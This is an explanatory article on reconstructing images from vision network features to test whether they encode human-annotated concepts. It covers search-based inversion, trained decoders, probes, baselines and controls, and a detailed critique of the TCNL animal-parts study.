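# Testing whether neural network features encode a concept by reconstructing images from them

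## What the test asks and what it needs

Researchers reconstruct images from features to find out what a vision network retains of the pictures it processes. They take the numbers the network has computed from a photograph, turn them back into an image, and compare the result with the original. If people have marked part of the original, such as an animal's head, researchers can compare just that part to test whether the numbers encode it.

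A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that computes new numbers from such an array in layers. Each layer works on the output of earlier ones, and the numbers it produces are its features. In a convolutional network, the older design, a layer slides small filters across the image and produces a map of responses for each filter. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes a list of features for each patch.

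In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) count the features in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its image encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid with 768 features in each cell. That makes 150,528 features, the same as the number of color values in the photograph. The encoder therefore has room for the whole picture, but its training did not require it to keep everything. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, ends in only 1,000 features, one for each class of object it can name. For both models, the number of features doesn't show whether they preserve a particular detail, such as a cat's head.

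In this test, a concept is something that people can name and mark in images, such as a head, a bed or a colour. Marking it usually means labelling the pixels that belong to it, and one pixel can belong to several concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) combined older labelled collections into a dataset called Broden, where a single pixel can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Somebody also has to decide which concepts are worth marking. In *TCNL*, Wang and Zhu (2022) surveyed 79 people to choose concepts for pictures of mammals, and settled on head, torso, leg and overall shape. A marked image, or the marked part cut out of it, is an annotated example and serves as the target of the comparison.

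Suppose a decoder, a network trained to turn features into images, receives the features of a photograph it has never seen and draws a cat's head tilted to the left, with a notch in one ear. The decoder had no other access to the photograph, so the features must have encoded the tilt and the notch. Allakhverdov and colleagues therefore use the similarity between the reconstruction and the original to measure how much of the original the features preserve.

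This inference has a weakness, because a decoder can add details it learned from its training images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, computed simple hand-designed features from grey versions of photographs, so the features held no colour. Their decoders still often made the grass and trees green, having learned from other photographs what grass and trees look like. Ears and whiskers in a reconstruction might likewise come more from the decoder's training on pictures of cats than from the features. This background knowledge is called the decoder's prior, and much of the work in running the test well is separating its contribution from that of the features.

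### Three claims that "encodes" can make

Even a perfect reconstruction can be interpreted in different ways, because "the features encode the head" can mean several things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" into three levels: a state may carry information, hold it in a usable form, or have its information used. The same three levels apply to "encodes".

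The least demanding claim is that the information is present, so that some method, however elaborate, could work out the head from the features. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a tangled form that takes much further processing to extract. They also mention an encrypted file, which arguably represents its contents only for someone with the key. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) includes this dependence on the reader in its definition of representation. Features *h* represent a signal *s* when π(*h*) = *s*, where π is a stated procedure for reading the features. A claim of encoding is therefore incomplete, on that definition, without a specified procedure.

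To test the further claim that the information is easy to read out, researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results to answer a question such as whether the image contains a cat's head. The probe does not produce an image. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

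One layer of a network can hold more information about an image than another, but in a form that is harder to read. *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of DINOv3-L, a 24-layer encoder trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. A small decoder rebuilt images from the first layer with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a rescaling of pixel error on which higher is better) of 40.95 decibels. From the last layer it reached only 28.09, which means roughly nineteen times the squared error. The accuracy of a linear probe for object classes rose from 6.5% at the first layer to 83.6% at the last. Lei and colleagues fitted the decoder to only a few images, so it could have stored part of them in its own weights, and the decibel figures are a poor guide to how well it would rebuild new photographs. Even so, the first layer held almost everything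 needed to redraw the images, though the linear probe could get very little from it about object class.

Probe scores can also be hard to interpret. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes predicted the positions of objects from DINOv3's features with an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect prediction. An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, reached 0.66 once the experimenters tuned the probe's settings. A good probe score therefore needs a baseline, just as a good reconstruction does. It is also possible for a probe to score poorly when the information is still there. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) uses grey images to trace an object's usual colour through vision-language models. In one of them, Molmo, the colour is hard for a probe to read at the end of the vision encoder and easy again in the first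 layer of the language part. The encoder's output may have contained the colour in a form the probe could not easily read, or the language layer may have worked it out from the object's identity.

A researcher may also want to claim that particular features encode the concept. Network Dissection, the method of Zhou and colleagues, tests this for individual filters of a convolutional network, called units, without generating images or training anything. For each unit, it keeps the strongest 0.5% of responses, enlarges the map of those responses to the size of the photograph, and lays it over regions that people have labelled. The score is the area where the map and label overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector of "cat" if its score exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, but Zhou and colleagues report that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged.

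They also tried mixing the units of a layer together with a random rotation. This loses no information and preserves the network's ability to tell classes apart, but it weakens the match between single units and concepts. Reconstruction would not detect this change, because a decoder trained on the rotated features could learn to undo the rotation. An ordinary reconstruction from a whole layer therefore doesn't show which features encode the head.

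The most demanding claim is that the network uses the information for its task. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in a vision transformer that they had trained to count squares and rectangles. They copied a patch's features from one image into the network's processing of another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the patch that held one object could flip the answer from one to two. The study covers only one network and artificial images, but it shows that a network can hold information that a linear probe can read at a place where it no longer affects the answer. For this reason, Hu, Jiang and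 colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computations change as expected.

Reconstruction bears most directly on presence. The decoder is separate from the encoder and may be far more complex than any part of it that reads the same features, so the decoder's success does not show that the features are easy to read. The procedure also does not involve the encoder's own output, so it cannot show that the encoder uses the features. Reconstruction is broader than a probe, which tests only for what it was trained to detect, because an image can reveal losses that nobody thought to test for. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder on only the four "registers" of the encoder DINOv2, which are lists of features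 that belong to no particular patch. The resulting images kept some of the colour and texture of the originals but lost most of the objects. The images show at a glance that the same features might pass a test for "green" and fail one for "dog".

### The four parts, with one photograph

Any version of the test needs annotated examples, a method for reconstructing images from features, a score, and controls. A photograph of a cat on a sofa can illustrate all four.

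An annotator outlines the cat's head, and software blanks out everything else, so the target is a head on an empty background. The annotator's decisions, such as where the head stops and the neck begins, will affect the score. A reconstruction that includes a little more neck will score lower, however faithful it is to the photograph.

The encoder then receives the whole photograph, without the line, and the researcher records the features at a chosen layer. Two common methods turn these features back into an image, and both are called feature inversion. The first, search, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the encoder computes nearly the same features from the new image as it did from the photograph. The second uses a decoder trained beforehand on many pairs of features and images. Search is meant to match everything in the features, including the sofa, so the researcher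 has to cut out the head afterwards. A decoder can learn to draw only the head, but it then also learns to find the head, which the encoder may not have done.

A score then measures how close the reconstruction is to the target. Two common choices are mean squared error and structural similarity. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between pixels in the same position, and it is 0 for identical images. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and it is 1 for identical images.

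Suppose the reconstruction of a cat's head scores 0.95 on structural similarity. Much of that score could come from the empty background, which fills most of the target and which any decoder can match once it has learned to leave the background empty. To check, the researcher gives the same decoder the features of a different photograph and scores the output against the first cat's head. If this baseline is 0.94, the right features have added almost nothing that the score can detect. If it is 0.60, the output clearly depended on them. Testing features from an untrained copy of the encoder also helps show how much of the result comes from the network's design and how much from what it learned. It is also useful to know the ceiling, which is the best score the reconstruction method could reach with perfect input. A score of 0.80 is a success if the ceiling is 0.82, but it might look like a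 failure if the ceiling is unknown.

### How the test developed

Researchers had already reconstructed images from hand-designed features when Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, became the first to do so from deep convolutional networks, using search. In a network close to AlexNet, they found that the convolutional layers kept photographically accurate information about the image, though reconstructions grew fuzzier with depth, and those from the deepest layers showed similar parts in different arrangements. A year later, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with trained decoders, which took about 5 milliseconds per image instead of 6 seconds. Both pairs of researchers studied the whole image. In 2022, Wang and Zhu introduced the comparison with parts that people had marked, scoring it with mean squared error and structural similarity.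 Since 2025, the method has spread to the large transformer encoders now in general use. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained decoders for CLIP, DINOv2 and several others, and Drexlin and colleagues trained them for DINOv2 and DINOv3. Both groups judged the results against whole photographs. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, departs from both the search and trained-decoder approaches. Because many different images can produce the same features, Shu traces a chosen feature back through the particular computation that produced it, and does not measure success by likeness to the original photograph.

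## A complete example: reconstructing annotated body parts from an animal classifier

The 2022 study by Wang and Zhu can illustrate the whole test because it contains annotated examples, a decoder, two similarity scores and a control. Its purpose was a little different, because Wang and Zhu wanted to build a classifier that people could understand. They trained the classifier to encode chosen concepts, then reconstructed those concepts from its features. They named the method Transparent and Controllable Network Learning (TCNL).

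### Choosing and marking the concepts

The 79 participants chose concepts for two tasks, telling mammals apart and telling scenes apart. All the mammals have a head, a torso and legs, so the same concepts could serve for every class. Scenes have less in common (a bed may never appear in a theatre, for example), so Wang and Zhu asked for concepts that appear in most of the scene images, which led to bed, sofa, shelf and seat. The participants also ranked the mammal concepts by how much each one matters when a person identifies an animal. The head had the highest weight at 0.44, followed by the torso at 0.22, the shape at 0.18 and the legs at 0.16.

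The mammal dataset has 500 images each of cats, dogs, cows, horses and pandas, with four annotated examples per image, or 10,000 in total. The scene dataset has 500 images each of bedrooms, living rooms, stores and theatres, also with four annotated examples per image, or 8,000 in total. It is unclear how every image can have four examples if some images lack a concept, such as a theatre with no bed. The paper does not explain what the target is in such cases. If it is an empty frame, the score for "bed" partly reflects how well the decoder produces an empty frame when there is no bed.

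For most concepts, annotators labelled the pixels that belong to the part. The "shape" targets are drawings of edges and don't depend on an annotator's judgement. They are computed with the Laplacian operator, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and gives large values where brightness changes abruptly.

### Training the features and the decoder together

Wang and Zhu applied the method to three standard convolutional classifiers: VGG, ResNet and AlexNet. The early layers of each network became a shared extractor for simple properties such as texture and colour. Its output goes to several separate stacks of deeper layers, one for each concept. For a photograph *I*, the head features are

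*x*(head) = *f*(head)( *f*(shallow)(*I*) ),

where *f*(shallow) stands for the shared layers and *f*(head) for the stack that belongs to the head. A classifier receives the features from all the stacks, joined end to end, and names the animal. The decoder, which Wang and Zhu call a concept mapper, receives the features of one concept and enlarges them step by step into an image of that concept.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

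Loss = λ · Loss(GAN) + μ · Loss(similarity) + η · Loss(classification).

The similarity loss is the mean squared error between the reconstruction and the annotated example. The classification loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The remaining term, Loss(GAN), comes from a discriminator, an additional network that learns to distinguish annotated examples from reconstructions. The rest of the system learns to produce reconstructions that the discriminator cannot distinguish from annotated examples. The constants λ, μ and η set the weight of each term.

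The similarity and discriminator losses update the concept extractors and the decoder, but not the shared early layers. The classification loss updates the early layers, the concept extractors and the classifier. Each concept extractor is therefore trained to produce features that the decoder can use to draw the part and the classifier can use to identify the animal.

The head features may therefore contain much more than the head. The head extractor receives information about the whole photograph, and none of the three losses penalises it for passing on the torso's markings or the pasture behind a cow. Training a decoder to draw the torso from the head features would show how separate the concepts are, but Wang and Zhu do not report doing this. *ConceptVAE* (2025), a system for ultrasound images of the heart, deals with a related problem. It divides its features into a concept part and a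 style part, and during training it also rebuilds the image with the style part set to zero, so the decoder must rely on the concepts.

The discriminator adds another difficulty because it rewards reconstructions that look like real heads in general. The decoder can therefore score well by adding plausible fur or whiskers that the features do not specify. Only the similarity loss pushes the reconstruction to match the head in the photograph.

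### The scores and the contrast run

With VGG-11, an 11-layer version of VGG, the reconstructed heads have a mean squared error of 54.82 and a structural similarity of 0.96. Errors of this size imply pixel values from 0 to 255, so the typical error is about 7 brightness levels, averaged over the whole frame. The paper's text does not state what surrounds the cut-out parts, but if the surroundings are blank and the decoder reproduces them accurately, the error within the head must be considerably larger. For a head that fills a tenth of the frame, it would be about 23 levels.

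Reconstructions of legs are even more accurate than those of heads, but reconstructions of edge drawings are much worse, with an error of 205.06 and a structural similarity of 0.77. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern, with an error of 44.44 and a similarity of 0.96 for heads, and 276.49 and 0.74 for edge drawings. Edge drawings are hard to match because a line that is slightly out of place doesn't overlap the original at all, so their worse scores don't show that the network encodes less about an animal's shape than about its head.

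A powerful decoder might draw a convincing head from almost any features. To rule this out, Wang and Zhu trained another VGG-11 with the same settings but without the constraint that makes the extractors encode the concepts. The decoder then had to reconstruct the parts from features learned only for telling the animals apart.

| Concept | MSE with constraint | MSE without | SSIM with constraint | SSIM without |
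|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 54.82 | 222.67 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Torso | 48.03 | 113.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Leg | 26.47 | 95.07 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Shape | 205.06 | 357.95 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Without the constraint, the squared error is about four times as large for the head and 1.7 times as large for the shape. If the decoder could draw good parts from any features, the two runs would have had similar errors. Wang and Zhu conclude that the good reconstructions come from what the model learned about the concepts, and the result shows that their quality depends on the features.

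This comparison does not show that the unconstrained features lack information about the head. They may contain just as much, but in a form that this decoder cannot use. In the full method, the extractors learn to produce output that suits the decoder, while in the contrast run the decoder has to work with features that were not adapted to it. A larger decoder might close some of the gap.

Structural similarity also stays high for features trained without the concept constraint, at 0.90 for the head and 0.94 for the legs, so a score of 0.96 is weaker evidence than it appears. An ordinary animal classifier may preserve most of the head anyway, or most of the 0.90 may come from blank surroundings. A baseline using features from the wrong photograph would help to decide between these explanations, but Wang and Zhu did not report one.

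### The risk of memorisation

Mean squared error is both the score and one of the losses the training minimises. This is common in machine learning and is harmless if the researcher computes the score on images the network has not seen. Wang and Zhu don't mention holding back any images, so the scores they report for each concept may come from the training images. Their classification accuracies, between 0.74 and 0.83 for the TCNL networks, are low enough to suggest that they did hold some back to measure accuracy.

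Without a test on new images, memorisation could explain much of the result. A network with millions of adjustable weights can store a good deal about 2,500 photographs. The head features would then only need to identify the photograph, and the decoder could draw the head it had memorised for it. The contrast run cannot rule this out, because its extractors were not trained to help the decoder tell cat photographs apart. Their features would therefore be worse both at identifying stored photographs and at describing heads.

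In a stricter design, *The pursuit of beauty* (2020) reconstructs faces from short lists of features that hold about 1/370 of the information in the original image. Its encoder and decoder were trained separately, with different objectives and without the test images. Most reconstructions still preserved the face's structure, pose and expression, so memorised images cannot account for them.

An even harder test is to leave a whole concept out of the training data. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026), which reconstructs pictures from brain scans, does this with object categories in some of its experiments. The equivalent for TCNL would be to train the decoder on cats, dogs, cows and horses and then give it the features of a panda. If it drew the black patches around the eyes, it could not have learned them from pandas in its training data.

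### Features trained to be decodable

Even with a proper split, TCNL would show only that a classifier can learn to encode heads in a form that a decoder can reconstruct. Researchers usually want to know what an existing network encodes, such as whether an ordinary VGG-11 encodes heads. The contrast run comes closer to testing that than the main result does.

The training also changed how well the networks classify, so a TCNL network can no longer be studied in place of the original. VGG-11's accuracy on mammals rose from 0.68 to 0.82, and ResNet-50's accuracy on scenes fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Changing the network was fine for Wang and Zhu, who were trying to improve it, but someone who wants to know what a deployed classifier retains has good reason to leave the encoder as it is and train only the decoder.

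Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, used a decoder to reconstruct images from the layers of given image classifiers. As a reference for what the decoder could do, they compared these reconstructions with those from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and redraw pictures. The autoencoder's features held more information about the original images, but the reconstructions from the classifier captured more of what matters for classification. Researchers can learn something about the classifier from such a difference because its features were not trained to help the decoder.

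*MEIcoder* (2025) reconstructs images from the recorded responses of neurons in living brains. Its losses resemble those of TCNL, with a weight of 0.9 on structural similarity and 0.1 on a discriminator. Training can adjust the decoder, but it cannot make the neurons' responses easier to decode.

Several later systems also train a decoder on concepts, but with a different target. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), the decoder rebuilds the whole input image from concepts the network found by itself. *Concept-SAE* (2025) turns concept scores and outlines back into the features of a vision model, and measures the squared error between features instead of pixels. The decoder of *DisParQ* (2026) predicts a frozen model's summary of the whole image from a description of its parts. All three measure how much of an image, or of a network's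 features, a set of concepts can account for, whereas TCNL measures how much of a concept the features can account for. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a list of parts might describe the head perfectly but omit most of the background.

### Neurons and decisions

Wang and Zhu also tested the network without reconstructing images. They gave it a full photograph and recorded how strongly each neuron in the last layer of the head extractor responded, then removed the head from the photograph and recorded the responses again. A neuron counted as related to the head if its response fell by more than the average for that layer. For the mammal concepts, all the TCNL networks had a larger share of concept-related neurons than the ordinary networks.

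ResNet did not follow this pattern on two of the scene concepts, "shelf" and "seat". The TCNL version reconstructs them well, with structural similarities of 0.92 and 0.95, yet it has a smaller share of neurons related to them than the plain ResNet. Wang and Zhu suggest that the classification loss may have interfered with learning these concepts. Another possible explanation is that they count the neurons whose response exceeds the average, regardless of how strong the response is. A few specialised neurons could therefore give the decoder all the information it needs and still produce a low share. If 5 neurons out of 100 respond strongly to a shelf and the others hardly at all, the share is 5%. If 50 respond weakly and the rest not at all, the share is 50%.

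Finally, Wang and Zhu used gradients to measure how much the classifier's output would change after a small change in the features of each concept. In VGG-11, the head features received a weight of 0.22, the torso 0.22, the legs 0.23 and the shape 0.33. The participants had given the head 0.44. Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to having constrained only the features, not how the classifier weighs them.

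The concept with the worst reconstructions therefore had the greatest influence on the decision, so reconstruction quality did not indicate how much the classifier relied on the features. The 0.22 may not reflect the head alone, because it applies to everything in the head extractor's output, which may include information about other parts of the picture.

### Other kinds of annotated example

TCNL's main target is a cut-out part in its original position, so the decoder has to get the location, size, pose, colour and texture of the head right. This makes a low score hard to interpret. A network might reliably detect a cat's head in the upper left but discard the pattern of its fur. Most people would say that such a network encodes the head, but its reconstructions would score badly. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) makes the related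 point about training that when an image also depends on style, the concepts alone cannot determine it, and a decoder needs additional variables to redraw it.

An outline leaves out colour and most texture, so it suits a claim about where an animal's edges are. A formula can produce outlines easily and consistently, but it responds to every sharp change in brightness, so a zebra's stripes would appear along with the edge of its body.

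Researchers can also reconstruct the whole image and use a mask to score only the part of interest. The decoder is then not trained to find heads, and the same reconstruction can be used for every annotated concept. Researchers can also compare the error inside the mask with the error outside it. If the sofa is as sharp as the cat's head, the encoder has preserved the photograph in general rather than heads in particular. However, a small part contributes little to the decoder's training loss, so the decoder may neglect details that the features contain.

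Masks can also come from software. *ConceptExpress* (2024), which extracts concepts from a single picture with a generative model, uses the segmentation program SAM to blank out everything except one concept. It then compares the masked picture with newly generated images of that concept, using features from the networks CLIP or DINO. Comparing matching pixels would make no sense because the generated images show the concept in new arrangements. A researcher who uses automatic masks to test for encoding also has to check that the program's mask for a head covers what people consider the head.

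None of these targets can separate a concept from whatever usually appears with it. *Revisiting Image Reconstruction for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) gives an example from a network that learned to label objects and reconstruct images at the same time. Some intermediate images in its decoder corresponded to particular kinds of object, but they also tended to include background pixels from those objects' usual surroundings. If cows nearly always stand on grass, features that respond to grass can help a decoder draw a cow.

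Pairs of images that differ only in the concept address this directly. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built two collections of such pairs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. For synCUB, an image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and kept its identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, the model removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella or a car, from a busier scene. An automatic classifier checked the edits in both collections, and the researchers discarded failures by hand.

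Klotz and colleagues used the pairs to test sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an encoder's features as a list in which only a few entries are active for each image. First they matched entries to human-annotated attributes by how often the two occurred in the same photographs. Then they checked whether the matched entries switched on when an edit added the attribute and off when an edit removed it. For one type of autoencoder, longer lists matched the bird annotations better up to a length of 2,048 entries, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. They conclude that agreement with annotations is not enough to show that an entry encodes an attribute, because the entry may respond to something else that appears alongside the attribute.

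A researcher could also use the same pairs for reconstruction, by decoding the features of both birds and subtracting one image from the other. Anything the decoder adds equally to both images would cancel out. If the remaining difference lay on the breast and matched the edit, it would be good evidence that the features encode the breast pattern, provided the editing model changed nothing else. It would provide little evidence of how completely they encode the rest of the bird.

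Finally, a researcher can use a generative model to make pictures of the concept from a written prompt. This avoids collecting and marking photographs, but a generated head differs from the one in the test image, so the reconstruction can't be compared with it pixel by pixel. The generated pictures can only be used to train a detector to recognize heads in general, which can then be used to evaluate the reconstructions.

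In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested how well generated pictures can replace real ones as examples of a concept. They took 41 concepts, from textures such as "striped" to objects such as "steeple", and had three image generators make 200 pictures of each. For both real and generated pictures, they computed a concept vector, the direction in a classifier's features that separates pictures of the concept from other pictures. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between the real and generated vectors was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator.

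The generated pictures were also less varied. Real pictures of the same concept had an average CLIP similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for generated ones. A detector trained only on generated heads may therefore miss unusual ones, so a faithful reconstruction of an unusual-looking cat could fail the test. Quality also varied greatly between concepts. The similarity between real and generated vectors was 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" but only 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron", so generated examples need to be checked against some real photographs of each concept.

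## Turning features into an image by search or with a trained decoder

Wang and Zhu trained their features to suit the decoder, but a researcher studying an existing network has to use its features as they are. Given the same features, search often produces a sharp picture with things in the wrong place, while a decoder produces a blurry but roughly correct one.

### How search works

The researcher runs the encoder on the photograph and stores the features. A program then fills a new image with random noise, runs the encoder on it, and measures the distance between the two sets of features. Next, the program uses backpropagation to compute the gradient, which is how fast the distance would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It adjusts each pixel a little in the direction that reduces the distance, then repeats the cycle. Backpropagation is also used to train networks, but here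 the program changes the pixels and keeps the encoder's weights fixed.

An encoder for two-pixel images might compute a single feature, the absolute difference in brightness between the pixels. This feature detects an edge but does not indicate which side is darker. For a photograph with the values (40, 200), it is 160. If the search starts from (130, 110), where the feature is 20, gradient descent on the squared distance from the photograph's feature value brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives (158, 82) and a feature of 76, and the second gives about (175, 65) and a feature of 110. The image eventually settles at (200, 40). Its feature is 160, so the search has succeeded, but the result is the mirror image of the photograph.

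In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi looked for the image *x* that minimises

‖*E*(*x*) − *h*‖² / ‖*h*‖² + λ · *R*(*x*).

Here *h* stands for the stored features and *E*(*x*) for the features of the candidate image. The first term is the squared distance between them, divided by the magnitude of *h* so that layers with large and small values are comparable. *R*(*x*) is a regulariser, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight.

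Their regulariser has two parts, each with its own weight. One sums the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from the mean, which heavily penalises extreme values. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches over speckle. Its usual form left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Some of the blur in these pictures therefore comes from the regulariser and is not evidence about the encoder.

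### Many images, one set of features

In the two-pixel example, any pair of values that differ by 160 fits the target. A search that starts from (100, 90) ends at (175, 15), because each step raises one pixel by as much as it lowers the other. A mild penalty for distance from a mid-grey of 120 would rule that answer out. But (40, 200) and (200, 40) are equally far from mid-grey, so the starting point would still determine which of them the search finds.

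Real encoders have the same problem on a much larger scale. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a flamingo from the last layers of a network similar to AlexNet. The reconstructions contained several copies of the bird, or of parts of it, at different positions and sizes, yet their features in those layers were nearly the same as the original's.

A close match between features is a poor guide to how alike two images look. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search on 100 photographs and expressed the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the typical distance between the features of different photographs. The mismatch was 10% at the first layer, where the reconstructions were almost exact, and 8.5% at the last, where only some elements of the original were still recognisable. With a much weaker regulariser, the mismatch at the last layer fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled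 anything natural.

Shu repeated this kind of search in 2026 on 16 photographs and a ResNet18 classifier, with three random starts and 2,000 steps per image. The features of the results had a cosine similarity of 0.958 to the target features, but the pixels had a cosine similarity of only 0.035 to the originals and 0.101 between results from different starts. A pixel score for any one of these images would be almost useless for judging what the features encode.

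Comparing the results of searches from several starting points helps show what the features encode. If the cat's head is tilted to the left every time, the features probably encode the tilt, unless the regulariser favours it. If the tilt varies, the features may not encode it, or may encode it so faintly that the search stops before recovering it.

### Many sets of features, one image

Conversely, many different sets of features can lead back to the same image. Onoo and colleagues tested how far they could move features from their original values before search failed to recover the photograph. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the VGG19, DINOv2 and CLIP features of 64 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They measured both the damage and the recovery by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means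 no relation.

Features from the lower layers of VGG19 could be damaged until their correlation with the originals was only 0.3, and the pixels recovered from them still had a correlation above 0.9 with the original photograph. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP behaved similarly. Recovery was less robust in the deeper layers, which researchers ask about most often.

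Redundancy among the features probably explains much of this tolerance to noise. One of the VGG19 layers in the study computes about 800,000 features from an image with about 150,000 colour values. Most random changes to these features produce combinations that no image could produce. Search can only return an image, so it finds the one whose features are closest to the noisy ones, which removes most of the noise. Onoo and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 simulated neurons whose responses all depended on a single position on a line. Even after heavy noise was added, the responses together still indicated the right position.

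They call the largest distance from which an image can still be recovered its representation size. In VGG19, this was larger for photographs the network classified correctly than for those it misclassified, especially in later layers, though they compared only eight of each. It was zero for images of pure noise. This may be partly because most runs used deep image prior as the regulariser. In this technique an untrained network generates the candidate image, and it reproduces natural pictures more readily than noise. They report that their findings also hold without it.

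A faithful reconstruction does not require accurate features. If search can still recover the cat's head from an encoder's compressed or damaged features, the information has survived. The encoder's next layer may still fail on those features, because it applies a fixed calculation and cannot search for the nearest plausible image.

### Tracing features back through the original computation

In a search, any image with the right features is an acceptable result. Shu's "source-grounded" inversion is meant to show what a chosen feature picked out in the specific photograph it came from, so it also uses a record of how the encoder processed that photograph.

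The method works backwards from the chosen features, one block of layers at a time. For each block, it takes the local derivative, which describes how the block's output would respond to a small change in its input for this photograph. Backpropagating the features through this derivative shows which inputs they depend on, but does not give the inputs' values. To estimate the values, the method multiplies the result by a matrix that Shu fits beforehand by least squares on about 4,000 other images. It then pushes this estimate forward through the same derivative, compares it with the block's output, and uses a second fitted matrix to correct the remaining error. It repeats these steps for each preceding block until it reaches the pixels.

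A trained decoder doesn't use a random start, and it takes 0.139 seconds per image, compared with 24.4 seconds for search. On the same 16 photographs, the decoder reached a pixel similarity of 0.939, compared with 0.035 for search.

A control experiment shows that this result is not strong evidence that the features encode the photograph. Shu combined the features of one photograph, A, with the local derivatives of another, B. On ResNet18, the output had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A, so the derivatives almost entirely determined which photograph appeared. A vision transformer gave a similar result, though its features affected the output more.

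A likely reason is that the derivatives record which units were active in every layer, including early layers that preserve nearly the whole image. Knowing which units were active can be informative even without their values. Dosovitskiy and Brox had replaced every non-zero feature in one of AlexNet's later layers with the same fixed number, and their decoder's reconstructions hardly changed.

The features do affect the output, which is empty when they are all zero and changes with the group of features selected. The method may therefore help show what a feature responded to in a given photograph. It is unsuitable for comparing a reconstruction with an annotated head, because the derivatives could produce a good likeness even if the features contained nothing about the head.

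### Training a decoder, and why it blurs

To train a decoder, the researcher freezes the encoder, runs it on a large collection of photographs, and stores each photograph with its features. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to reduce the average squared error between its outputs and the photographs. The trained decoder can then reconstruct a new photograph from its features in only one pass.

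When several images share the same features, a decoder trained to minimize squared error tends to output their average. Suppose the training set for the two-pixel encoder contains equal numbers of the images (40, 200) and (200, 40). Both have the feature 160, so the decoder must output the same image for both. If it always outputs (40, 200), the squared error per pixel is 0 for half the images and 160² = 25,600 for the other half, or 12,800 on average. If it outputs (120, 120), every pixel is wrong by 80, and the average squared error is 80² = 6,400. The uniform grey image has half the error of the sharp one, although it matches neither training image and contains no edge.

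The same holds for any number of images. For a single pixel *v*, the average error is ½(40 − *v*)² + ½(200 − *v*)², and its derivative is zero at *v* = 120, the mean. In general, the decoder with the lowest squared error is

*D*(*h*) = the average of all images whose features are *h*, weighted by how often each occurs.

Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the "expected pre-image". If the features determine where an ear is, the ear appears in the same place in all the compatible images and is sharp in their average. If they don't, the ear is blurred. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore interpret the amount of blur as a sign of how much variation the features ignore.

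The weighting is one way the decoder's prior affects the output. If (40, 200) were three times as common as (200, 40) in the training set, the best output would be (80, 160). This output has a faint edge with the dark side on the left, although the feature contains no information about which side is darker. Similarly, if most cats in the training photographs face left, a decoder may draw a faint left-facing cat from features that encode only the presence of a cat.

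The error of any decoder also has two parts. One is the spread of the compatible images around their average, which is 6,400 in the equal mixture. No decoder can remove this part, because the features don't determine which of those images was the input. The other is the gap between the decoder's output and the true average, which a larger decoder or more training could reduce. Either part can make the error high, so a high error does not by itself show that the encoder discarded the information.

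### What the first decoders recovered from AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals but gradually lost fine detail in deeper layers. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, which no longer has a grid of positions. Even so, the decoder for the final layer recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects from the layer's 1,000 class values.

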